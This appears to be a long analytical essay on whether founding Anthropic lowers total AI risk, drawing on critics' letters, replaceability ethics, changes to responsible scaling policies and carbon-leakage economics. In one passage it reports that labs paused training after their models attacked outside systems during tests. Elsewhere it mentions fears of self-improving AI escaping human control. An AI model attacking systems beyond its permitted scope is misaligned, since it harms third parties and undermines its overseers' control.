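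Anthropic's draft federal bill of 2026 raises a similar problem. Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, defended it by arguing that Congress should override state law on AI safety only in return for a very strong national standard, and he promised revisions. Mowshowitz replied in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that the draft contained no such standard. He granted that a circulated bill is a request and not a company's ideal law, but he thought Anthropic seemed content with a compromise that he would now find unacceptable. Lawmakers can easily take a weak opening proposal from the company best known for caution as the upper limit of what is reasonable.

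Others accuse Anthropic of the opposite. Albergotti reports that David Sacks, then the White House's chief adviser on AI, accused Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, of using "fear-mongering" to capture regulation. In *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by the Los Angeles Times, experts say the two companies' warnings help them set the terms of their own oversight. A spokesperson for Anthropic replied that the company had called for regulation for years. It would be odd for people to feel reassured by a company that keeps saying its technology could kill people, and some of its statements must make the race look less acceptable. The reputation argument is a plausible reason for s to be negative, but the evidence so far doesn't settle the sign of s.

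### The MisAnthropic Statement

The Center for AI Safety also led *The MisAnthropic Statement*. *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (The National, 2026) reported at least 80 signatories, and the Center later reported more than 1,000. The signatories accuse Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while the company "races to build it first", of undercutting its safety pledges, and of having "lobbied for self-serving regulation".

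The weakened pledges bear on m, the race on a, and the lobbying on s or a, depending on the law. The signatories estimate none of these and don't say who would take Anthropic's place if it were gone. Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) observed that the letter is an accusation about the company's conduct, not a technical test of its models. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, argued in the announcement that a company can't convincingly call itself safe while weakening its earlier commitments. That's a reasonable point about honesty, but it could also be true of a company that lowers total risk.

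The list of names is impressive, but it is weak evidence that Anthropic has accelerated AI development. One signatory is Guillaume Verdon, a leading advocate of accelerationism, the movement for developing AI as fast as possible. Mint noted that supporters of faster and slower progress had both signed. Someone who wants AI sooner is unlikely to object that Anthropic has brought it forward. People can also agree with the phrase "self-serving regulation" for opposite reasons, since one reader may take it to mean rules too weak to bind Anthropic and another to mean rules that burden its smaller rivals. The signatures show wide distrust of the company, but we can't infer from them that a thousand people think it raises total risk.

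The Center goes further than the signatories in its newsletter, saying that Anthropic has advanced recursive self-improvement "more aggressively than any other company" by concentrating on AI that writes code. This is a claim about a, and the company's own figures partly fit it. Mint reported that Claude accounted for more than 90 percent of Anthropic's code contributions in September. To convert that into months, we would need to know how much later OpenAI or Google would have reached the same point without Anthropic to chase.

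### What distrust of rivals may cost

In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Shaya Zarkesh (2026) challenges the replacement condition itself. Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, came to lead an internal research infrastructure team, and quit about three months before publishing the letter on 26 November 2026 (updated 1 December). Zarkesh left partly after losing confidence that Anthropic's existence made the world better off.

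In the letter, Zarkesh makes the familiar charge that Anthropic has accelerated AI development by pushing the frontier itself, helping Chinese developers who train their models on Claude's answers, and pressuring OpenAI and Google to concentrate on self-improving AI. But Zarkesh is more worried about cooperation. Anthropic justifies its speed largely by saying that it can't trust others to lead, so it has an incentive to keep distrusting them, because its own acceleration would be harder to defend if it took a kinder view of its competitors.

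This gives Anthropic a motive to overestimate m in the inequality. Overestimating m would make the company's presence look more valuable than it is. It would also make the company reluctant to sign an agreement that slowed everybody, and such an agreement is the most promising way to bring a below zero. Zarkesh says that Anthropic's rivals came to share many of its concerns about AI, which suggests that m has shrunk since 2021.

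The letter's main example is OpenAI's decision to publish its models' perplexity losses, which measure how well a model predicts text. Laboratories normally guard these numbers closely, and OpenAI had no assurance that others would publish theirs. Zarkesh sees the release as a gesture of goodwill and a possible basis for an agreed limit on the speed of development. He admits, though, that OpenAI may favour this measure out of self-interest, and that it is only a rough guide to the harm a model can do. One disclosure is modest evidence that a rival has become trustworthy. Amodei's own call for a coordinated slowdown also suggests that distrust hasn't ruled out cooperation.

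Zarkesh's testimony deserves some weight because Zarkesh held a responsible job at Anthropic and still praises its alignment research, its work on regulation, and its recent decisions to bring in outside evaluators and delay its next large training run. Even so, Zarkesh finds the company's net impact "hard to justify", though without estimating its size. That judgement covers Anthropic's past, and Zarkesh thinks it is now in an extraordinary position to influence AI for the better, so the letter isn't an argument for closing the company.

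### The reply that critics compare Anthropic with nothing

Defenders answer that the AI race would continue without Anthropic. In the discussion of Samin's claim, a commenter described the company as a middleman between investors who want to fund AI research and researchers who want to be paid to do it. The commenter argued that if Anthropic had never existed, the money would have gone through OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, which would have lobbied harder against regulation. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, similarly said that companies continue despite the danger because of commercial incentives and a belief that they are racing "other, less responsible AI developers", according to TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026).

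The reply works well against *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which names no alternative. It works less well against Ellen, who describes the alternative as a slower field in which Google hesitated, or Zarkesh, who thinks the alternative companies are better than Anthropic believes. Both can accept that someone else would have built powerful AI and still say that Anthropic made it come sooner. The middleman argument rules out that speedup only if the total amount of money and talent was fixed, which is disputed.

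Jacob Coxon, who researched training at both OpenAI and Anthropic, gave a different answer when he resigned in September 2026. He agreed that people at Anthropic understand the stakes and believe nobody else will act responsibly. But in his view, a company that tries to solve AI safety at racing speed needs "extraordinary confidence that there are no better trajectories available" (Financial Express, *'I resigned from Anthropic'*, 2026). This puts the burden of proof on the lab. If nobody can tell whether the lab's effect is good or bad, Coxon would count that as a reason against racing, while Anthropic's defenders tend to see it as leaving them free to act on their best guess.

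His standard is attractive for a decision that could kill people who never agreed to it. But it can't show that total risk is higher with Anthropic than without it, because an unproven case may still be correct. A commenter on Ellen's history pointed out that if people who worry about AI risk refuse to work on its capabilities, those who remain will on average worry less. The commenter then asked the more useful question of how much time the refusal would have to save to be worthwhile. With the invented numbers at the start of this section, the answer is five months. Ellen, Samin and Zarkesh all believe that Anthropic has done more harm than good, but none of them estimates how many months the world has lost because of it.

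## The case against judging a lab by comparison with its rivals

Some critics object to the comparison with rivals itself. They hold that a company may not excuse exposing everyone to a grave risk by saying that its competitors are worse, even if they are. If these critics are right, founding Anthropic could have been wrong even if the inequality comes out in its favour.

### If I don't, someone else will

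Philosophers have often discussed this excuse using examples from weapons research. In *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), Bernard Williams described George, a chemist who has small children and badly needs work. An older colleague can get him a job in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but the colleague answers that George's refusal won't close the laboratory, and that the job will go to another chemist who has no scruples and will pursue the research more zealously.

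A utilitarian, who judges acts only by their results, thinks it is obvious that George should take the job. Williams objected mainly to the claim that this is obvious. On the utilitarian view, George is as responsible for what the zealous chemist would do as for what he does himself. Williams thought this left no room for integrity, because other people's plans could always require George to act against his deepest convictions.

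George would easily pass both conditions of the test. The job exists whether he takes it or not, he is less dangerous than whoever would take it instead, and his reluctance slows the research down. But Anthropic's founders started a new company rather than filling an existing job, and a frontier company that worked as reluctantly as George would soon fall behind. So someone could think George should take the job and still doubt that his example supports Anthropic's case.

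Williams's objection is weaker when many lives are at stake. In his companion example, Jim, a traveller, can save nineteen captives by shooting a twentieth, who would otherwise die with the rest. Williams supposed the utilitarian was right that Jim should shoot. If a careful lab would prevent millions of deaths, its founders' wish to avoid personal involvement should count for little. But Jim knows what will happen if he refuses, while the founders have to guess what will happen if they don't start the lab.

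Jonathan Glover's 1975 paper *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* separated two versions of the excuse: that my contribution is too small to matter, and that someone else would do the same thing. He answered the first by imagining a hundred bandits who each steal one villager's lunch of a hundred beans. The bandits later have moral doubts, so each takes one bean from every bowl instead. The villagers go just as hungry, but each bandit can now say that nobody would notice what he took. Glover counted each bean as a hundredth of a lunch.

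That answer doesn't refute the second version. If another bandit would have taken my place, the villagers lose the same number of beans whether I join or not. Glover thought people who use this excuse often overlook side effects, such as the influence that one person's refusal has on others. In the inequality, that influence is part of s and a. His reply therefore keeps the comparison with a world in which someone else acts, and improves it.

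Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm, even if that one act makes no difference. Suppose two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. On Parfit's view, both act wrongly, even though each can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway.

AI companies could be in a similar position. Imagine five labs, each with a system that has an even chance of causing a catastrophe, independently of the others. The total risk is about 97 percent. If one lab withdrew, the risk would still be about 94 percent, so each lab could truthfully say it adds about three percentage points. Those additions total roughly 16 points, leaving 81 points that no lab counts as its own. Parfit's principle explains why all five are to blame.

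It is less helpful to someone deciding whether to take over one of the five places and run it more safely, because that person would lower the total risk but also join the group endangering everybody.

The usual consequentialist reply comes from work on choosing a career. In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2014), William MacAskill argued that someone who wants to do good can often do more by taking a well-paid but morally controversial job and donating much of the pay than by working for a charity. Part of his reasoning is that somebody else would have done the controversial job anyway, so the harm would have happened regardless, while the donations are an added benefit. A safety-motivated lab can make the same argument with safety research in place of donations.

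MacAskill later set a strict limit on it. In 2017 he and Benjamin Todd, writing for 80,000 Hours, the careers charity they founded, concluded that it is almost always a mistake to take a seriously harmful job for the sake of a greater good. They thought people should give some weight to moral rules against causing harm, even when unsure those rules are correct. If working at an AI lab turns out to mean building something that might kill everyone, it would be among the most harmful jobs.

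The replaceability argument is still a good answer to the question of total risk. People who never agreed to be endangered would presumably rather face a 15 percent risk than a 20 percent one, whoever causes it. But they could fairly ask for better evidence than the founder's own estimate that the risk would otherwise have been 20 percent. Courts have sometimes been unpersuaded when mining companies argued that someone else would supply the coal.

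### One founder after another

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman told Elon Musk in an email that he thought humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it seemed "good for someone other than Google to do it first". They and several others announced OpenAI that December. The email became public through Musk's later lawsuit against the company.

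The feared rival's leaders included people who had thought about the danger. Google had bought the AI company DeepMind the year before, and one of DeepMind's founders, Shane Legg, had called AI his number one risk for the century.

Anthropic followed in 2021. In 2023 Musk signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. He then said he wanted to offer a third option besides OpenAI and Google that would hopefully do more good than harm, and a few months after the letter he announced his own company, xAI. In 2024 Ilya Sutskever, another founder of OpenAI, started Safe Superintelligence, which promised to shield its work from commercial pressure and to advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead.

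These founders' arguments differed. In his email, Altman explicitly compared OpenAI with a rival, while Sutskever mostly promised a better way of working. But each founder added a company to a field he considered dangerous, and gave the company's better intentions or design as a reason.

A lab founded as an alternative to a rival can become the rival that others cite when they found the next lab. Altman wanted an alternative to Google, and six years later Anthropic's founders wanted an alternative to OpenAI. Anthropic, xAI and Safe Superintelligence all have founders who helped to start OpenAI or worked there. This sequence doesn't prove that any of the founders was wrong, because each new lab could be more careful than the last and could lower total risk.

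OpenAI's founders left something large out of their comparison. Without OpenAI, those three companies would probably not exist in anything like their present form. Any months by which they have brought dangerous systems forward therefore count partly towards OpenAI's a, and any benefits they have brought count partly towards its s. A founder in 2015 couldn't have predicted all this, but anyone who starts a lab after seeing it happen should allow for the chance that some of the staff will decide the lab has become reckless and leave to start another.

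The inequality can include these later companies because it compares whole worlds. Founders apply a much narrower test in practice. They ask whether they would be more careful than the companies they can see, and they answer the question themselves.

A founder who would lower the risk passes that test, but so does one who would raise it and sincerely believes otherwise. Passing is therefore weak evidence about the lab, especially since the people most confident in their own carefulness are the most likely to start one. An outside evaluator could check whether a lab's safeguards work, but could not inspect the company that would have existed instead.

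### A fixed ceiling or a comparison with rivals

An aircraft maker can't get an unsafe plane approved by showing that a competitor would have built a worse one. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, want AI companies to follow a similar rule. A company should say in advance how much risk it will accept, in both probability and severity, and pause if it can't stay below that level.

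One study scored the published safety policies of twelve AI companies on 65 criteria, many of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, but its 34 percent is still poor by an absolute standard. No company reached 25 percent for defining how much risk it would accept. The scores cover written commitments, not what the companies do.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless the company's safeguards kept the risks "below acceptable levels". It put no number on "acceptable". A footnote added that if another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would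 be small". This is the same reasoning as in the example of the five labs.

The exception had broadened over time. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research organisation GovAI, that the original 2023 policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a bad actor scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. The second version, from 2024, required only that a rival be about to cross one of Anthropic's thresholds without similar protections.

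Version 3 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, made the comparison with rivals central. It now separates what Anthropic will do regardless of other developers from what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promises on its own to keep its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons. Stronger measures, such as security that would probably stop a hostile state from stealing its most powerful models, are now recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" alone.

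Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan told TIME, in remarks that Futurism quoted, that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models." Yet Anthropic also wrote in the policy that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, so it was changing its rules in advance.

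In the announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave more practical reasons. Tests had often failed to show whether a model had crossed a threshold, so the thresholds hadn't persuaded other people to act. Governments had moved slowly. Some of the protections needed for later models might be impossible for one company to provide alone, and Anthropic cited a RAND report that called the highest level of security "currently not possible". Anthropic could have kept its promises by defining them weakly, and it deserves some credit for not doing that.

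It also made three promises that depend on its competitors:

- If it has a highly capable model, or is about to, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as long as needed to make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise ends when it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for safety, it will match or exceed their protections, and delay until it can.
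- If a competitor adopts a clearly better protection that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, though not necessarily delay.

"Highly capable" is a demanding standard, since it originally meant a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. In the first two cases, Anthropic also has to be confident about what other companies are doing, and those companies have good reasons to keep that secret.

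Williams and Freund point out that the default has changed as a result. Anthropic used to begin with strict requirements and could relax them if rivals were careless. Now it begins with weaker requirements and strengthens them if rivals are careful or far behind. So when it can't tell how careful its rivals are, it is no longer held to the strict requirements. If every company adopted the new policy, each might wait for strong evidence about the others before strengthening its requirements, and none would have to do so first.

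Anthropic later softened this a little. In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026), the company says it would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases too. This does not commit it to pausing, though it did postpone a training run that autumn.

People disagree about how much Anthropic gave up. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always been able to revise its promises, but that it had been easy to get the impression of "binding ourselves to the mast". A commenter on LessWrong replied that Anthropic employees had repeatedly described the policy as an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, pointed out that Karnofsky wasn't at Anthropic when it made the commitments. The footnote supports Karnofsky on what the document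 allowed. But if employees used the policy to reassure people who would never read the footnote, those people have a fair complaint.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to support it, because they doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused and preferred an honest policy to a promise it wouldn't keep. They still saw value in the old promise, since a real pause would have shown the world that Anthropic thought the danger was serious, and could have led others to act. If Anthropic instead reports a high risk and then justifies going ahead, that won't have the same effect.

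Stelling and colleagues found clauses similar to Anthropic's at Google DeepMind and Meta, and OpenAI put one in its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025.

| Company and policy | When the comparison matters | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (2025) | A rival reaches, or is about to reach, a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards, and this seriously endangers the world | Anthropic may lower its requirements, but must acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate |
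| OpenAI (April 2025) | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI may adjust its requirements if it says so publicly, finds that this doesn't meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm, and stays more protective than the rival |
| Google DeepMind, version 3 | The company is deciding whether to deploy a model | It may use the small size of the added risk, relative to competitors' models, to justify deployment |
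| Meta | A model might help someone carry out a catastrophic attack | The threshold applies only if the model would "uniquely enable" the attack |

OpenAI's clause had the most safeguards on paper. Meta's wording is the most permissive because it doesn't require an emergency. If two companies' models would both help with the same attack, neither model is unique. Stelling and colleagues found that the previous version of Google DeepMind's policy had no such clause, and that the company had weakened some commitments without a clear explanation. Anthropic, by contrast, explained its changes at length.

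Stelling and colleagues warn that one company's lower standards become the baseline for the next. Suppose two labs each allow themselves one percentage point more risk than the other's latest system. If they start at 10 percent and take turns, one of them will reach 20 percent after ten releases between them, and neither will have broken its own rule. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, replies that a fixed threshold could put a careful company at a disadvantage when its competitors continue with weaker safeguards. Both points are correct, so although a company has a reason not to stop alone, everyone else has a reason to want rules that no company can relax because a competitor's standards are lower.

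A fixed ceiling is clearly better for a government that can bind the whole industry. When a single company can't bind anyone else, a ceiling only determines when that company must stop, and whether its stopping lowers total risk depends on the same quantities as before. Williams and Freund draw the natural conclusion that a company which blames a collective action problem should push harder for regulation than Anthropic was.

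### Coxon and "it's happening anyway"

Coxon's resignation in early September 2026 brought this dispute to a much larger audience. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* that he wrote on X that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was "acting responsibly". He thought OpenAI's staff hadn't absorbed the stakes, while Anthropic's had but were "locked in a race to get there first". According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he said that private companies shouldn't be deciding alone whether to develop such systems, and that the safety work was inadequate for the pressure on it, though he didn't call it fake.

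He asked researchers at the labs whether they should just keep working because "it's happening anyway" or "take this moment to call for different conditions".

Coxon had little to gain financially from leaving. He told Axios that he quit two months before any of his Anthropic equity vested, though he still held equity in OpenAI. But he had been at Anthropic for only four months, and he said he hadn't seen it compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He feared what a company under pressure to race would do later. As evidence on m, his testimony is therefore mildly favourable to Anthropic's past conduct.

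Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with much of what Coxon had written. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent, and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, though he believed it was trying its best. This was a personal estimate, and other researchers give far lower ones. But no regulator would accept a risk close to that for an aircraft or a reactor. Someone who believes the estimate and keeps working at a frontier lab has to justify the work by comparing it with what others would do.

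Coxon challenges the assumption that AI development would happen "anyway". Version 3 of Anthropic's policy defines a "marginal risk analysis" as an argument that its own systems' risks are relatively lower given the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". If that argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve. But rivals do some things in response to Anthropic, and the risks from those actions aren't unavoidable. Researchers at every leading lab can also make the same excuse by pointing to the other labs. In July more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs, some of them senior researchers, signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development, so many of the people doing this work apparently want it to go more slowly.

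One researcher's departure barely changes the pace of AI. If Coxon's post lowers risk, it will be by changing what other people do. The post had more than 115 million views when he spoke to Axios. Both companies had paused some training that summer after their models attacked outside systems during tests, which suggests that the race can be slowed. But on 28 August, less than two weeks before Coxon resigned, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

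## What fossil fuel research shows about "someone else will supply it"

Coxon's doubt about the word "anyway" is partly about how much of a lab's work other companies would have done if the lab had never existed. That share is the replacement rate.

Oil and coal producers also defend themselves by saying that someone else will supply what they don't, and economists have estimated how much of the lost supply others replace. Their term for this is market leakage, or carbon leakage when they are counting emissions. If a well in New Mexico closes and a producer on another continent pumps more oil as a result, no record connects the two, so economists calculate leakage from estimates of how buyers and sellers respond to prices.

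### How prices determine the replaced share

When a producer leaves oil in the ground, the price rises. Other producers then pump more, which replaces part of the missing oil. Consumers also buy less, so total oil use falls.

Let e_s be the price elasticity of the other suppliers, which is the percentage by which they raise output when the price rises by 1 percent. Let e_d be the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which consumers cut their purchases, taken as a positive number. (Neither is related to the e in the earlier inequality.) Suppose a small producer that supplies x percent of the world's oil shuts down, and the price rises by P percent. Other suppliers then produce about e_s × P percent more, and consumers buy e_d × P percent less. Together, the two responses have to close the gap:

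**e_s × P + e_d × P = x**

So P equals x / (e_s + e_d). The other suppliers provide e_s × P of the missing x, which gives

**replaced share = e_s / (e_s + e_d)**

For example, if e_s is 0.6, e_d is 0.3, and the producer supplied 0.9 percent of the world's oil, removing that oil raises the price by 1 percent. Other producers then add 0.6 percent of world supply, and consumers use 0.3 percent less. Other producers therefore replace two thirds of the missing oil, and the remaining third is a real reduction in consumption.

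Others would replace the same share of a producer's oil whether the producer is large or small. A producer a hundred times smaller would move the price a hundred times less, but others would still replace two thirds of its oil. So a company can't show that its output would be fully replaced just by pointing out how small it is.

Full replacement happens only if consumers buy the same amount at any price or other suppliers can provide any amount at the current price. Prest, Fell and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating the Emissions Reductions from Supply-side Fossil Fuel Interventions*, derive the same formula and call full replacement an "extreme claim". They add that closing a field achieves nothing if it would have closed anyway.

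### What the estimates look like

Prest and colleagues filled in the formula with published elasticities for crude oil. They preferred long-run values because producers and consumers can adjust very little within a few months. Nine supply estimates averaged 0.42, and 21 demand estimates averaged 0.33. At those averages, other producers would replace 56 percent of each barrel withheld.

The replaced share is very uncertain. The supply estimates run from 0.25 to 0.55 and the demand estimates from 0.12 to 0.53, so the most extreme pairings give replaced shares of 32 and 82 percent. The researchers discarded a demand estimate of 0.04 as implausibly small, but even that estimate, combined with the average supply estimate, gives 91 percent, which is still below full replacement.

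The net cut in emissions also depends on how dirty the replacement oil is. It equals the missing barrel's emissions minus the replaced share times a replacement barrel's emissions. A barrel from Canada's oil sands causes about 650 kilograms of emissions over its life cycle, compared with a world average of about 520. The net cut is about 350 kilograms if average oil replaces it, but only about 280 if other oil from oil sands does. For different kinds of oil, the central estimates of the net cut are mostly between 40 and 50 percent of the missing barrel's emissions.

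Prest and colleagues repeated the calculation 1.53 million times with different plausible inputs, and emissions fell in nearly 99 percent of cases. This is weaker evidence against full replacement than it looks, because every run used elasticities that put the replaced share below 100 percent. Emissions could rise only if the replacement oil was much dirtier than the oil it replaced, and the runs mainly show that oil fields rarely differ enough for that to happen.

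Erickson and Lazarus's earlier paper, *Impact of the Keystone XL pipeline on global oil markets* (2014), applied a simple supply and demand model to a proposed pipeline for Canadian oil. The US State Department had calculated that the pipeline could add 27 million tonnes of emissions a year. According to Climate Home News' *Keystone climate impact ‘four times’ greater than US govt estimate*, the paper put the figure as high as 110 million, because the extra oil would slightly lower world prices and people would burn more oil.

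Lazarus and Erickson (2014) explained in a reply to a critic that their full range was zero to 110 million tonnes, and they acknowledged deep uncertainty. The result depends on how much additional oil the pipeline would cause companies to produce. If trains would have carried the same oil, the pipeline adds none. Another route could replace the pipeline, and other oil could replace the oil inside it. Similarly, whether an early investor in Anthropic could be replaced is a separate question from whether the company itself could be.

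In *Climate Policies in a Fossil Fuel Producing Country*, Fæhn, Hagem and colleagues (2017) looked for the cheapest way for Norway, an oil producer, to reduce global emissions through action at home. They modelled how fossil fuel markets would respond and compared the costs of burning less with the costs of extracting less. They concluded that most of the reduction should come from extracting less oil. That conclusion depends on other countries replacing much less than the full amount of oil Norway leaves in the ground. If they replaced every barrel with equally dirty oil, extracting less would cost Norway money without reducing global emissions.

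The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (BOEM), the US agency that manages offshore drilling, uses a multi-fuel model called MarketSim to estimate how much other energy new offshore oil and gas would displace. In one BOEM comparison, onshore US oil accounted for 12.1 percent of the displacement and onshore gas for 11.7 percent. Under a different baseline forecast, these shares rose only to 13.2 and 13.3 percent. A September 2026 memo for BOEM on the latest baseline update also reports that the choice of baseline makes little difference.

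But a model can be insensitive to its baseline and still depend heavily on its elasticities. *MarketSim 2020 Updates* (Price and Ehrnschwender, 2021) reports that the agency's contractors, when reviewing the elasticities, asked three academic experts about several of the most important ones for supply. If specialists need outside judgement on a market economists have studied for decades, we should doubt anyone who claims to know the replacement rate for AI labs precisely.

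### What courts have made of full replacement

The Tenth Circuit's *WildEarth Guardians v. United States Bureau of Land Management* (2017) was the first major ruling on this by a US federal appeals court, according to E&E News' *Court spurns BLM's 'irrational' approach to climate review*. The case concerned four coal leases in Wyoming that would extend the life of two mines producing about a fifth of American coal. The Bureau of Land Management had concluded that refusing the leases wouldn't lower national emissions, because other mines would supply the same amount of coal.

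The judges found no data behind this conclusion. The bureau hadn't shown that other mines could easily supply a missing 230 million tons a year at a similar price. It had written that the replacement coal would cost more, but hadn't considered that power companies might then burn less coal. A government forecast that the bureau relied on elsewhere included a scenario in which coal cost 52 percent more in 2030 and the country used 16 percent less of it.

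The Tenth Circuit called the assumption of perfect substitution "irrational" and ordered the bureau to redo its analysis. One judge objected to his colleagues' comments on climate science but agreed with them about the economics. The ruling's practical effect was modest because the court left the existing leases in place, and companies were already mining under three of them.

Officials made a bolder claim about Liberty, an offshore oil project in Alaska whose approval was challenged in *Center for Biological Diversity v. Bernhardt* (Ninth Circuit, 2020). The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, which had approved the project, estimated that drilling would cause 64.57 million tonnes of emissions and that not drilling would cause 89.94 million, because the replacement oil would travel further and come from countries with weaker environmental rules. This is very close to the argument that a careful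 lab is better than the careless one that would replace it.

Oil from the Liberty project would lower prices, so consumers outside the United States would burn more. BOEM had assumed that their consumption would be the same with or without the project. The agency defended this assumption by saying that one project would have at most a negligible effect on foreign consumption. But that effect has to be compared with the project's own output, which is also small.

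The Ninth Circuit threw out the approval, partly for this reason and partly because of errors concerning polar bears. It held that BOEM had to estimate the foreign emissions or explain thoroughly why it couldn't. The court didn't object to counting replacement oil, and it rejected a separate complaint about how BOEM had compared drilling with not drilling. BOEM's estimate had favoured the project because it counted replacement oil but omitted the change in foreign oil consumption. BOEM later examined how its models could include foreign emissions, and the published method for its 2024–2029 leasing programme has a section on them.

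An Australian judge went further in *Gloucester Resources Limited v Minister for Planning* (2019). Chief Judge Preston of the NSW Land and Environment Court refused consent for an open-cut coal mine, and he wasn't convinced that a new mine abroad would make up for the lost coal. According to the passage reproduced in Environmental Law Australia's *Gloucester Resources case*, this would depend on supply, demand and price differences, and he would not assume any replacement without evidence about them. Clayton Utz's *New decision rejects long-standing arguments concerning greenhouse gas emissions* notes that the refusal rested mainly on social and economic grounds, so his reasoning about replacement wasn't decisive.

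These courts decided what someone has to show before relying on a replacement rate, but none of them estimated the rate itself. In each case, the evidence for replacement was missing or one-sided. That is a good reason to distrust an unsupported claim that someone else will supply the fuel, but it doesn't show that the true replacement rate was low.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Oil suits this kind of analysis because barrels are fairly interchangeable and sell at a world price, whereas there are only a few frontier AI labs and their products differ. A customer who couldn't buy Claude might choose ChatGPT or wait. The formula also describes small changes in a large market, and losing one of a few labs would be a large change. A new company might form in response, or there might be no response at all.

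Chips may offer a closer comparison, since all the labs buy them. If a lab stops buying chips, the price falls, other buyers take more, and manufacturers make fewer. By the same reasoning, other buyers take e_d / (e_s + e_d) of the chips the lab would have bought, with both elasticities measured in the chip market. If the factories would run at full capacity either way, e_s is close to zero and other buyers take nearly all of them. Full replacement is therefore more plausible for an input in fixed supply than for oil. But manufacturers can change their production plans over several years, and some of the other buyers won't be building frontier AI.

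A bigger difference is that every lab can use a training method once it's known, whereas a barrel of oil can be burned only once. Suppose a lab does 100 units of work on AI capabilities. Without it, rivals would do 20 more units because they would win its customers, but 50 fewer because they would have less to copy and less reason to hurry. In total they would do 30 fewer units, so the replacement rate is minus 30 percent. Without the lab, the world would do 130 fewer units, more than the lab's own 100.

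In real energy politics, refusing one mine could lead to less mining elsewhere if other countries follow the example. Preston thought that developing countries might be encouraged to cut emissions if developed countries went first, according to the extract published by Environmental Law Australia. The oil formula excludes this effect because it assumes that other producers respond only to the price and never pump less when it rises.

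The replacement rate can also exceed 100 percent. For example, a careful lab might spend 80 percent of its computing power on capabilities and the rest on safety research. If a rival that spends 95 percent on capabilities took over all the lab's chips, it would do about 119 percent of the lab's capabilities work, even if the total supply of computing power stayed the same. The rate could also exceed 100 percent for a lab that had helped pass a law slowing its competitors, because without the lab they would all go faster.

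Timing also matters more for AI than for carbon emissions. A tonne of carbon dioxide does much the same harm whether someone emits it in March or in December. But if a rival would have done everything an AI lab did a year later, the lab has still brought dangerous systems forward by a year, even though the long-run replacement rate is 100 percent. So even proof of full replacement in the long run wouldn't show that the lab meets the acceleration condition.

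Energy economists have also studied timing, but their results don't apply easily to AI labs. In the Hotelling model of 1931, producers eventually extract all of a fixed stock, and prices affect only when they do it. Prest and colleagues point out that replacement would then be zero in the long run, because other producers would eventually have pumped their oil anyway. They reject the model because the evidence for it is weak and some oil will probably never be extracted.

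*Supply- versus Demand-Side Policies in the Presence of Carbon Leakage* (Hagem and Storrøsten, 2019) finds that when a group of countries credibly announces future cuts in supply, emissions elsewhere happen later, probably because other producers hold back oil to sell when it is scarcer. An AI company has much less reason to wait for a rival's planned slowdown, because an unreleased model loses value as others catch up, while oil left in the ground can still be sold later.

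### How much worse the replacement has to be

The 56 percent figure for oil is not an estimate for Anthropic, because the replacement rate for AI could be negative, partial or above 100 percent. As with oil, though, full replacement is one extreme possibility among many, so a lab that relies on it needs evidence for it.

The arithmetic of dirty oil carries over as well. Leave aside speed and influence, and assume that risk is proportional to the amount of dangerous work. Let L be the replacement rate, r the risk from the lab's work, and R the risk if a rival did the same amount. With the lab, the risk is r. Without it, the risk is L × R. The lab lowers risk only if

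**R / r > 1 / L**

If rivals would do all of the lab's work in its absence, the lab only has to be safer than they are to lower total risk, which is the replacement condition. If they would do only part of it, being safer isn't enough. Suppose the lab's work carries a 10 percent risk, and the same work done by a rival would carry 12 percent. If rivals would do two thirds of that work without the lab, the risk would be 8 percent, so the lab adds two percentage points even though it is safer than its replacement.

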